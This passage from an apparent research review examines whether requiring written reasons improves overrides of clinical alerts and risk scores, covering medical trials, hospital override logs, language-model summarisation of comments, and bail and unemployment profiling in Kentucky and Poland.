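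The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared from the record but had no similar sign that the emails had ended. They also think peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of clinicians' self-image. The relapse suggests that written justification worked mainly while it was required. If writing reasons had convinced doctors that their usual reasons for prescribing were weak, more of the improvement should have lasted.

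After an intervention ends, its effect can last for some decisions and fade for others. *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) describes an 18-month trial of prompts that drew clinicians' attention to the harms of unnecessary care and appealed to their concern for their reputation. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that after the prompts ended, the reduction in unnecessary urine tests lasted, but the reduction in prostate cancer blood tests among older men did not. An organisation that wants the effect of a reason requirement should plan to keep the requirement. If it considers dropping the requirement, it should measure each type of decision separately.

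### A less certain result for opioids

Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, adapted the prompt for opioid painkillers. Their trial covered 48 practices in three US health systems and 22,616 patients who had a new complaint, such as back pain, joint pain or headache, and no opioid prescription in the previous year. At every practice, clinicians who ordered an opioid for such a patient saw an alert with a short checklist from a guideline. Some practices received only this alert. At others, clinicians also had to write a justification, received monthly emails comparing them with their peers, or both.

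The adjusted odds ratio for justification was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 1.18. This result is compatible with anything from roughly halving the odds of a prescription to modestly increasing them. For peer comparison, the odds ratio was 0.60 (0.38 to 0.96). Because the two intervals largely overlap, the trial doesn't show that peer comparison works better than requiring justifications.

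Low prescribing is one plausible reason for the uncertainty. Based on records from one of the health systems, the researchers expected clinicians to prescribe opioids at 15% to 20% of visits, and they sized the trial to detect a drop of 2.5 percentage points from 20%. Clinicians actually prescribed opioids to 3.1% of patients overall and 4.2% in the control group. A drop of 2.5 points from 4.2% would have meant eliminating about 60% of prescriptions. The health systems were already running other campaigns against opioids, so the remaining prescriptions may also have been the ones clinicians felt surest about.

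Clinicians in the opioid trial's control group also saw the alert and the guideline, so the odds ratio of 0.74 measures what a written justification adds to an alert. The 7-point difference in BEARI measures the combined effect of the alert and the justification. The opioid trial is therefore the better test of the justification, although its estimate is imprecise. If the alert caused much of the effect in BEARI, the opioid trial should show a smaller one.

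The prompt was also weaker because the committees that govern record systems at the participating institutions asked the researchers not to add a line stating that a clinician had given no justification. Clinicians could therefore leave the field blank without this being flagged in the record. This could well have reduced the effect, but neither trial compared the justification prompt with and without the line. Testing the idea would take a trial that randomises only the line.

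The timing of the alerts may have limited their effect in all groups. Clinicians still prescribed after 394 of 447 recorded alerts (88%), and Kraemer and colleagues suspect that most had made up their minds before placing the order. By then, a doctor may have promised the patient a prescription. The 88% does not capture all deterrence, because a clinician who knows that an order will trigger a request for a reason may never place it.

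The peer comparison result is hard to attribute to the emails, because the odds ratio was already 0.60 in the months before the researchers sent the first one, and 0.59 afterwards. Clinicians knew which group they were in and may have changed their behaviour in anticipation, or the practices in that group may have prescribed fewer opioids from the start. The researchers had planned to check prescribing in the year before the trial, but could not extract accurate data.

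Over the following 12 months, 12.9% of patients in the justification group received an opioid, compared with 10.4% in the control group. Long-term use was also higher, at 4.9% against 3.2%, but the adjusted difference was small and could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.08, 0.94 to 1.24). These results provide no evidence that asking for a reason at the first visit reduced later opioid use.

### Trials that involve an algorithm

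*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. An algorithm scored patients with advanced cancer on risk factors from national guidelines to identify those who should see a specialist in palliative care, which treats symptoms and supports patients alongside their cancer treatment. At seven of the clinics, the oncologist of each patient identified received a message explaining the referral. An oncologist who objected could reply within 48 hours and was supposed to give a reason. Otherwise, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment.

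Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients at these clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% at clinics without the system. Oncologists opted out for only 31 of 296 patients. The reason requirement should not get much of the credit, because the trial tested it as part of a package. The system also identified the patients, made referral the default and had a nurse make the call. Patients were referred even if their oncologist never opened the message, so the low opt-out rate is weak evidence that oncologists agreed with the referrals.

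The most common reason oncologists gave for opting out, in 12 cases, was that the patient's symptoms or general condition were not bad enough to need a specialist. The algorithm had little information about how patients felt, apart from screening questionnaires on depression and distress, so the oncologists may have been correcting it with facts it lacked. Patients whose oncologists opted out did not differ meaningfully from the others in their recorded characteristics. This could mean that the doctors used information from outside the record or that they chose arbitrarily, and 31 cases are too few to tell which.

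A larger trial under way in Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland adds justification prompts to a machine-learning model. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, describe a model that estimates each patient's risk of an opioid overdose over the next three months and updates the score every week. The researchers randomised 181 primary care practices to three arms:

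- Usual care.
- A flag in the record showing that the model considers the patient at elevated risk.
- The same flag, plus prompts to prescribe naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and to justify risky opioid prescriptions.

In the third arm, a clinician is asked to explain starting a flagged patient on an opioid, prescribing a high dose, or combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that makes overdose more likely. Clinicians can dismiss or postpone the request. A dismissed request returns at the next visit where it applies, but a written reason stops it for three months. This gives a busy clinician some incentive to type anything at all.

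When a patient is flagged, the clinician gets a prompt to explain the prescription, but not to say whether they agree with the model. A doctor who thinks the model has misjudged the patient can write that, but a doctor who accepts the risk score and still considers the opioid necessary gets the same prompt. The log will therefore mix disagreements with the model and exceptions to prescribing advice, unless someone sorts the entries by hand.

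Enrolment began in March 2025. The main analysis covers 798 patients, all enrolled by late May, and total enrolment had reached 1,662 by December 2025. Gellad and colleagues expect results by mid-2027. Their main measure, taken four months after enrolment, gives a patient one point each for having naloxone, not taking a high opioid dose and not combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the justification prompts from that of the naloxone prompt because both appear only in the third arm. To set the sample size, the researchers assumed that the full package would raise the share of patients with naloxone from 12% to 20.7%. They expected much smaller increases in the share of patients without a high dose (from 90% to 92.7%) and the share without the risky combination (from 94% to 95.3%). A better overall score could therefore come almost entirely from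 clinicians accepting an offer to prescribe naloxone, which they can do without giving a reason.

The researchers will also report the three components separately, which should help. Fewer high doses and fewer risky combinations would suggest that the justification prompts had an effect, but not conclusively, because a reminder about naloxone can itself make a clinician reconsider an opioid. A fourth arm with only the flag and the justification prompts would give much stronger evidence, although it would still not separate the effect of the alert from that of the written reason.

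### Fewer departures and better decisions

BEARI counted every antibiotic for a listed diagnosis as inappropriate. This is a reasonable measure of accuracy for colds and flu, because antibiotics rarely help and the researchers excluded patients with complicating illnesses. In the identity from the previous section, g was almost certainly negative, so the fall in departures was an improvement.

Opioids are a harder case because, as Kraemer and colleagues accept, a short course is right for some patients, such as those in severe pain or those for whom other drugs have failed. They counted prescriptions but did not measure pain, so their data could not show whether a patient who got no opioid was spared a needless drug or denied a useful one. The same limitation affects an opioid trial listed by Syfrah (2020), a website that reproduces clinical trial records. The trial combined justification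 with other prompts, and its main outcomes were the total doses that clinicians prescribed each week. In mPROVEN, patients who receive no opioids automatically earn two of the three points, even if their doctor stopped a drug they needed.

The antibiotic pilot checked for harm more directly. A physician reviewed patients who left without an antibiotic and came back within 30 days with a bacterial infection. The physician did not know which measures each clinician had received. There were 18 such visits, and an antibiotic at the first visit might have helped in eight of them. None of the eight patients died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups. This is reassuring, but a pilot with 28 clinicians could easily miss a rare harm.

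A reason log could not replace such a review, because it contains only the departures that doctors went through with. When a doctor cancels an order, the prompt leaves no entry. Researchers have to follow the patients to learn about these abandoned departures. They did so in the Tennessee trial, where the referral system reduced the share of patients who received cancer drugs in their last two weeks of life from 16.1% to 6.5%. It did not improve patients' reported quality of life, although about half of those surveyed had dropped out by the final questionnaire.

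*Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a review of 54 randomised trials of many kinds of prompt in primary care, found that prompts improved some measures of quality. Evidence that they improved patients' health was less consistent. The reviewers suggest that prompts may help clinicians write more complete and accurate notes.

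## What people write when a reason is demanded

Hospitals have collected millions of stated reasons for overriding software alerts. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and may show an alert, for instance that the drug interacts with another one the patient takes. If the doctor overrides the alert instead of canceling or changing the order, many systems ask for a reason. These alerts typically come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, but they still provide the best evidence of what people write when software asks them, many times a day, to explain a disagreement.

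### Four million overrides in Riyadh

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined the alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh from June 2015 to December 2017. The software produced about 4.4 million alerts, and staff overrode 95.2% of them. To override an alert, a doctor had to choose an entry from a menu and could then type an explanation. One menu entry was "No overridden reason selected", so a doctor could satisfy the requirement without giving a reason.

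| Entry | Share of overridden alerts |
|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 43.3% |
| No overridden reason selected | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 5.5% |
| Physician addressed | 3.0% |
| Six other menu entries | 2.4% |
| Free text | 0.3% |

"Physician approved override" only restates that a physician overrode the alert. Together with the entries with no reason, it makes up 81% of the log. The next three entries identify who decided or contain a claim that somebody looked at the problem, but none includes a fact about the patient that a colleague could check.

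The free text was little better. Of 13,461 typed entries, 68% were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Others appealed to authority, like "DR DECISOON". A few gave an explanation, such as that a patient's refills fell due on different dates and the doctor was issuing them all at once. Only about one override in a thousand came with readable free text.

An override can be appropriate even if the entry is empty. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79.5% appropriate, but they had to open the patients' records to do so. The share was lowest for newly recorded drug allergies, at 16 of 37 overrides. The 79.5% is not an estimate for the whole log, because the pharmacists reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, while warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of all alerts.

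Alsaidan and colleagues compare their results with those of an American inpatient study, in which clinicians overrode about 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers in that study considered about 60% of overrides appropriate. The share was 98% for duplicate drugs but only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. A hospital therefore can't tell how careful its doctors are from a high override rate or a long list of reasons.

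### How the menu shapes the answers

A coded reason is one that a person picks from a fixed menu. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) examined the coded reasons for overriding drug interaction alerts at ten American healthcare organisations in 2016. Clinicians overrode 91% of about 3.1 million alerts and gave a coded reason for 71% of the overrides. The menus contained 177 different reasons in total, with between three and 100 on each menu.

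Three categories covered 78% of the reasons given: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. This figure is weaker evidence about American doctors in general than it seems, because one organisation supplied two-thirds of the recorded reasons. Only half of the organisations offered the most popular category, monitoring or taking precautions, so doctors at the others could not choose it even when it was their reason.

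Half of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many organisations used one menu for every kind of medication alert, so a doctor warned about an interaction could answer "Patient is NOT pregnant". Clinicians chose these irrelevant reasons 84,911 times, or in about 4% of entries. This is a rough minimum for careless choices, since a doctor who clicks at random will often pick a reason that sounds sensible.

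Two organisations required a reason and got one every time. Where a reason was optional, clinicians gave one for 8% to 82% of overrides. The lowest and highest of these rates both came from organisations with only three choices on the menu, so a short menu isn't enough to make people answer. Wright and colleagues still recommend short menus tailored to the alert, because people may pick at random from a long list.

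Many of the reasons people select from a menu are promises to do something later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times. In 88% of these cases, they selected an option saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The menu had no option for disagreeing with the recommendation. Clinicians expressed disagreement in the 98 free-text comments, where they also wrote that a patient could not tolerate the drug or that the decision belonged to someone else.

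A promise is easier to check than an opinion, because a reader can look for the blood test or the changed dose. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), a study of interaction alerts in primary care, reviewers considered just over two-thirds of the overrides appropriate. Clinicians carried out the promised action in fewer than two-thirds of those cases. Some may have forgotten, since the software usually only stored the promise. Wright and colleagues found only one organisation where a doctor could order the monitoring directly from the alert, and only for a few interactions. They also point out that a doctor can choose "defer to pharmacist" without the system notifying one.

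Coded reasons are easy to count within a hospital but hard to compare between hospitals. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, a report for a US government health agency, found no widely adopted way to classify them. They gathered reasons from 30 articles and six organisations and sorted them into six groups:

- The advice doesn't apply to the patient.
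- The advice comes at a bad moment or in the wrong setting.
- The evidence behind the advice is weak.
- The recommended action could harm the patient's health.
- The patient wants something else.
- The action is inconvenient or not feasible.

The groups are for analysts, who would translate each hospital's menu into them. Boxwala and colleagues consider the wording too abstract to show to doctors. They keep "patient declined", when it is given without further explanation, outside the main scheme because it is common but analysts learn little from it.

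### The same alerts with a menu and with a blank field

A natural experiment compared two inpatient prescribing systems that used the same database of drug interactions, one offering coded reasons and the other a free-text field. The study included only alerts that occurred at both sites and that physicians had to acknowledge, 15,636 in a year. The reasons given at the coded site matched those at the free-text site in only 46% of cases.

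Part of that mismatch could come from differences between the doctors or patients at the two sites. But the menu also left out many reasons that physicians typed as free text. They often wrote that the alert was inappropriate and explained why. Those explanations are the most useful part of the log for anyone trying to repair the alerts. Free-text reasons are hard to count, though, because physicians word the same reason differently. They wrote "will monitor as recommended" in 209 different ways.

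Clicking a reason is faster than typing one, and people who can do either rarely type. Free text made up 0.3% of the entries in Riyadh and 0.6% at another hospital, studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. An organisation that adds a comment box to a menu should therefore expect few comments, mostly from people with something unusual to report or a complaint.

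Those complaints can reveal broken alerts. Aaron, McEvoy and Ray (2019) tested this in *Cranky comments* and found malfunctions in 26% of the alert rules. In one such case, an alert kept advising insulin for emergency patients, and doctors kept replying that the patient was already on insulin. The alert had a logical error that made it miss some earlier doses. If doctors could only have chosen from a menu of reasons such as "benefit outweighs risk" and "will monitor", their answers would not have revealed the fault.

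Both free-text boxes and menus are easy to evade, but evasion is easier to spot in free text. An entry like "Gjgfh" is obviously not a reason, so a reader can at least count how many people refused to answer. A doctor who clicks the top item on a menu without thinking leaves the same entry as one who chose it after thinking. For privacy reasons, Wright and colleagues decided not to collect free text, which often contains confidential patient information and sometimes passwords.

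### Reasons that colleagues could see

Few of the doctors in these logs had much reason to expect that anyone would read what they wrote. The accountable justification prompts in the previous section, however, warned clinicians that colleagues could see the text. Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, read all 560 justifications that 50 primary care clinicians wrote during three pilot studies in Chicago. The prompts concerned opioids, risky drug combinations in older people, and unnecessary prostate and urine tests.

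Clinicians gave a reason in 64% of cases and otherwise let the software record that they had given none. They answered 76% of the prompts about opioids but only 21% of those about tests. The average justification was 28.7 characters long, about the length of "chronic pain, stable on meds". Most named a diagnosis or symptom, gave context such as other treatments that had failed, or noted a conversation with the patient.

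Three physicians then rated whether each justification, on its own, supported the decision. They rated 29% as appropriate, 6% as inappropriate and 65% as uncertain. They considered "kidney stone" an uncertain reason for an opioid and "inoperable chronic pancreatitis" an appropriate one, and judged that "Pt insistence" did not justify a prostate test. The raters had to discuss 70% of the entries before agreeing on a category, so a colleague who glances at the record would probably struggle to judge them.

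The share of uncertain justifications varied widely by type of decision. None of the 15 justifications for prostate tests was uncertain, compared with 78% of those for new opioid prescriptions. Reviewers can judge a prostate test against a short list of acceptable reasons, such as bone pain or a past rise in the blood marker. Pain is a reason for almost any opioid prescription, so a few words about it don't distinguish good prescriptions from bad ones.

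These entries are clearly better than the free text from Riyadh, but visibility may not be the cause. The Chicago clinicians worked at clinics that had volunteered, and they saw the prompts in roughly 870 cases, or about 16 each over most of a year. They also had no menu to click instead. Brown and colleagues had no comparison group whose reasons stayed private, so they couldn't test whether an audience improved the writing. They found that a visible reason can still be too brief to assess. If accountability depends on a colleague questioning the decision, that colleague will usually need the rest of the patient's record.

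### Too many alerts

The Riyadh software produced 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient drug orders. A doctor prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger several warnings about duplicate drugs. The doctor learned nothing new from these warnings but had to give a reason for overriding each one.

Staff at the two hospitals overrode about 4,500 alerts a day. Writing a reason for each would have taken them more than 12 hours a day in total at ten seconds per reason, or about 75 hours at a minute per reason. Nobody had set aside that time, and the quickest way to save it was to click whatever entry closed the window.

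Researchers call the result alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* describes one explanation, cognitive overload, in which people receive more information than they have time to deal with. *Learning from Disagreement* cites evidence that both workload and repeated exposure contribute. According to *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US agency AHRQ, the problem grows as clinicians see more alerts. A doctor who has dismissed fifty useless warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it. Any reason the doctor then gives can't explain a judgment about that warning, because the doctor didn't make one.

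Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing "No overridden reason selected" from the menu. Every override would then have a recorded reason, but more of those reasons would probably be "Physician approved override". Their other main recommendation, producing fewer irrelevant alerts, is more promising. That would leave more time for each answer and remove the cases in which the only honest answer is that the alert was useless.

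### Making the override harder

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan had few alerts of the most serious kind and made them hard to override (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015, *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*). To order two drugs that their package inserts warned against combining, a doctor had to get that day's password from a pharmacist, enter it and click a reason, such as an emergency or a planned change of dose.

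The researchers found 170 such alerts in a year, counting repeated attempts with the same patient and drugs only once. Doctors cancelled 59 of the orders and overrode the other 111 alerts. Nearly all the reasons they selected were "others". The number of alerts can't explain this, since the hospital had about 550 doctors. Nasuhara and colleagues suspect negligence, but the doctors may have just explained themselves to the pharmacist and seen no point in doing so again for a computer. The system recorded that a pharmacist had issued a password but not what the two had discussed, so any real reason went unrecorded.

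The doctors may well have been right to go ahead. The researchers found no harm from the combinations in the patients' records up to 28 months later, although 111 cases are too few to rule out a rare injury.

A hard stop is an alert that the user can't bypass. Hospitals rarely use them. A trial in Philadelphia tested a "nearly hard stop" that appeared when clinicians ordered warfarin for a patient on trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, or the reverse. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic that can increase the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the nearly hard stop or the usual procedure. Penn Medicine, the university health system where the trial took place, reports that 57.2% of the nearly hard stops had the desired effect, compared with 13.5% of alerts in the control group.

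The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients who needed one of the two drugs had received it late. None came to harm, and four delays among 194 near-hard stops is not a high rate. But the trial's main measure would have missed these delays, because it counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed it.

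Requiring a reason is gentler than a hard stop because the doctor can always proceed. The Hokkaido results suggest that adding obstacles doesn't improve what people write, even when it makes them reconsider the order. To get better reasons, the hospital could have asked the pharmacist to record what the doctor said.

### When a machine reads or writes the reason

Language models make free text much easier to use. Doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center left 85,886 override comments in a year, far more than the staff who maintain the alerts could read. In *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), Liu, McCoy and colleagues used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to summarise 3,919 comments about eight alerts. They first removed empty comments, single characters, "ok" and anything that looked like a password. Two physicians summarised the same comments by hand.

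Five experts rated the summaries without knowing who wrote them. On a five-point scale, they gave GPT-4 an average of 3.4 for completeness and the physicians 2.7. Scores for clarity and accuracy were about equal, and the experts found no invented content. Eight alerts is a small sample, but models have improved a lot since. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to list three to five of the doctors' actual comments under each reason, so a reader can check the summary against them.

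Two studies from 2026 use language models to sort medical reasons into categories, though neither concerns overrides. In *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues (2026) set out to find and classify the reasons patients stopped taking a drug. In *Factors and determinants of primary care to tertiary care referrals in Singapore*, a model assigned each referral note to exactly one category, and the researchers audited 100 notes by hand. If this works for overrides, a hospital could collect reasons that are both detailed and easy to count. Doctors could type a few words, and a model could recognise all 209 ways of promising to monitor a patient. But allowing only one category per note would lose information when a doctor has two reasons.

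The problem is harder when a model writes the reason. Suppose it reads the patient's record and drafts "benefit outweighs risk; patient has tolerated this combination since March", and the doctor clicks to accept. The draft would be longer and more readable than most of the entries in Riyadh or Chicago. But the doctor would no longer have to think of a reason and write it down, so the only remaining pressure to reconsider would be that a colleague might read the text under the doctor's name.

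A model that drafts the reason from the record alone can't include what the patient said five minutes ago. It will instead find the most plausible justification in the record, and a busy doctor may accept it because it sounds right. The log would then contain a good reason that played no part in the decision, instead of the gibberish that shows readers where nobody gave a reason.

It would be safer to have the doctor write first, even if only "kidneys bad, no NSAIDs". The model could then correct the spelling, add the relevant test result and ask a question if the reason is unclear. The log would keep the doctor's own words next to the edited version. This takes longer than accepting a draft, so it would suit a small number of important alerts better than 4,500 a day.

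Better alerts would also make the reasons more valuable. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in which a language model warned clinicians about possible errors in their notes and plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 91.8% of the model's responses as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4% of the 1,000 cases. Reviewers of the older drug alerts often found that doctors were right to override them, and an empty reason usually did little harm. If the advice is mostly sound, a clinician's reason for rejecting it is much more likely to reveal either a mistake or information the model lacked.

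## Reasons for departing from risk scores in courts and public services

Courts use risk scores to help decide who may leave jail before trial, and some employment offices have used scores to decide who gets help finding work. Judges in Kentucky routinely overruled recommendations of release, while employment counsellors in Poland almost never overruled a computed category, although both could do so by giving a reason. The rules look alike, so the difference probably lies in how much effort an override took and what could happen to the person afterwards.

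### What a Kentucky judge has to record

After an arrest, an American judge sets bail, the conditions for leaving jail until the trial, which often include paying money. To inform the decision, Kentucky court officers used a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points, mostly for their criminal record. Five points or fewer meant a low risk of missing court or being rearrested, six to 13 a moderate risk, and 14 or more a high risk.

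The Kentucky General Assembly's *HB 463*, a law that took effect in June 2011, made release without money bail the default for defendants who pose a low or moderate risk. The court "shall" release them on their own promise to return or on an unsecured bond, which costs them nothing unless they break its terms. The law also tells judges to document their reasons in a written order, but only for certain decisions:

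- Defendants in jail earn a credit of $100 a day towards their bail. A judge who refuses the credit because a defendant is a flight risk or a danger to others must explain this in writing.
- For misdemeanors (lesser offences) without injury or sexual contact, bail may not exceed the fine and court costs for the most serious charge. A judge who lifts this limit for a flight risk or a dangerous defendant must explain that too.
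- For some drug offences that normally lead to probation, a judge who denies release must give written reasons.

Kentucky's general default of releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants doesn't require judges to explain a departure. In 2012 the Kentucky General Assembly's *HB 54* required judges to consider the risk assessment, but it didn't add a duty to explain. The wording also lets judges avoid the default, because they decide whether a defendant "poses" a low or moderate risk. A judge who disagrees with a low score can find that the defendant is dangerous, and the duty to release then doesn't apply.

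The state's public defenders read the law more strictly. Their August 2011 newsletter argued that a judge needs written findings to depart from what the law says a judge "shall" do (Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy, 2011). On this reading, an appeal court could check whether the evidence supported those findings and, if it didn't, order the judge to drop the demand for money. Previously, appeal courts had asked only whether the judge had clearly abused their discretion.

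In practice, judges had to do much less. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that a court officer phoned the judge within 24 hours of booking, described the defendant and the alleged incident, and got a decision in a few minutes. To override the recommendation, the judge only had to say a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". That phrase restates the legal test without naming a fact about the defendant, much like "Physician approved override" in the hospital logs.

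### What Kentucky's judges did

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared release rates before and after the 2011 law. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. The actual rate rose from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its old level.

The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases and others virtually never did. Release rates still varied widely years later. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Pretrial Bills in 2022 Kentucky General Assembly Are a Mixed Bag*, courts released defendants without financial conditions in 40% of all cases in 2018, but in 5% of cases in McCracken County and 68% in Martin County.

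Stevenson and Doleac point to the judges' incentives. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters may punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but they may not notice when a judge jails someone harmless. Compared with the risk of losing votes, saying "flight risk" on the phone is no burden to a judge.

The recommendation did affect judges' decisions. Albright found that decisions not to require money rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants after the law took effect. Part of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to hear them. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. This is compatible with the small change in the release rate, since some defendants who no longer had to pay would otherwise have paid and been released.

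Albright's explanation is that a recommendation gives judges cover. In a simplified form of Albright's model, a judge demands money when

chance of misconduct × cost of blame > chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, a detention brings the judge 1 unit of criticism, and a release that goes wrong brings 10. The judge then requires money bail from anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 5%. If an official recommendation halves the criticism for a release that goes wrong, to 5 units, the threshold rises to 10%, even though the judge's view of each defendant has not changed. Better information is a less likely explanation, because judges already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law changed.

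In Virginia, advice to judges had even less effect. In 2002 the state adopted a tool to identify the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders, so that judges could divert them to probation or another lighter sentence. Judges diverted 34% of eligible offenders before the change and 33% after it. The median judge diverted about 40% of those the tool recommended, while individual judges ranged from around 20% to almost 70%. Stevenson and Doleac note that some judges may have wanted to be more lenient but had no suitable programme nearby. An override made for that reason is little evidence about the judge or the score, but if judges recorded the reason, the legislature would know where to fund programmes.

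### Changing a profile in Poland

In 2014 Poland's employment offices began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". The software put about a third in the lowest profile, which shut them out of most forms of help. They had no right of appeal. A counsellor could change the computed profile, but the software recorded the change and the counsellor was supposed to type a justification.

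Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures reported in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. They knew about the option, since 49.3% of them had used it at least once. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the counsellors' reluctance to the written justification, because it took time and the ministry could inspect every change. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes.

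In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and the average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. Spending two minutes writing a justification would have lengthened such an interview by more than a third.

However, counsellors had an easier way to influence the result. The tool took the answers to eight of its 24 questions from existing records. Counsellors filled in the rest after talking to the unemployed person, who couldn't see the permitted answers or which one the counsellor ticked. One question, about what made it difficult to take up work, had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Some counsellors decided in advance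 that a homeless person belonged in the lowest profile and made sure the person was placed there.

Counsellors made undocumented judgments in nearly every interview, but none of these appeared as an override. The ministry could read a justification for only one profile in 170. Persell and colleagues found no such evasion among doctors who saw the antibiotic prompt, whereas the Polish counsellors described it themselves. An organisation that requires reasons for changing a score therefore also needs to check the inputs, for example by comparing how different counsellors answer the same question for similar people.

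| | Kentucky judges | Polish counsellors |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No money bail for low and moderate risk | The computed profile |
| What an override took | Usually a few words by phone | A typed justification |
| Who could check it | An appeal court, if the defendant appealed | The ministry, which could see every change |
| Another way to get the same result | Hardly needed | Choosing different answers in the interview |
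| Share overridden | About 63% of eligible defendants (median judge) | 0.58% of profiles |

The comparison suggests, but cannot prove, that oversight by a superior deters far more overrides than requiring a reason that nobody follows up. Elected judges have an independence that counsellors in a public office lack, and the judges had a strong motive to depart from the default. Nobody measured how often Polish counsellors would have changed profiles without the rule, and the rate might have been low anyway because they could easily adjust the answers instead. A later government withdrew the tool in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against it on procedural grounds.

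### Which overrides beat the score

Neither override rate shows whether the decisions were good. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures the quality of bail judges' decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw two risk scores and a recommendation, which they could overrule.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one because more people are released. To avoid penalising leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. If the algorithm had released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores and 14 of them had missed court or been arrested again, its rate would be 17.5%. The 2.5-point difference measures how much worse the judge was at telling risky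 defendants from safe ones.

Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore used the outcomes of people whom only lenient judges released to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. They got similar results with several other estimation methods and definitions of misconduct.

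On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The better judges did not override less often, or for different kinds of defendants, as far as the recorded data show. They had similar experience and politics to the weaker judges, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The researchers found more tentative evidence that the main difference was how the judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey about money bail, the better judges gave much more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also read too much into out-of-state addresses,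 which predict little, and became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

A reason requirement should therefore deter overrides based on a recent alarming case, a weak sign such as an address, or something the score already counts, but not those based on a relevant fact about the defendant that the score omits. Simply making every override take more time or trouble can't deter the first kind selectively, because good and bad judges override equally often and in similar cases. It would still have lowered misconduct in this city if it had reduced every judge's overrides by the same proportion and left release rates unchanged, because the average override did harm. But it would also have prevented some of the overrides that improved on the score.

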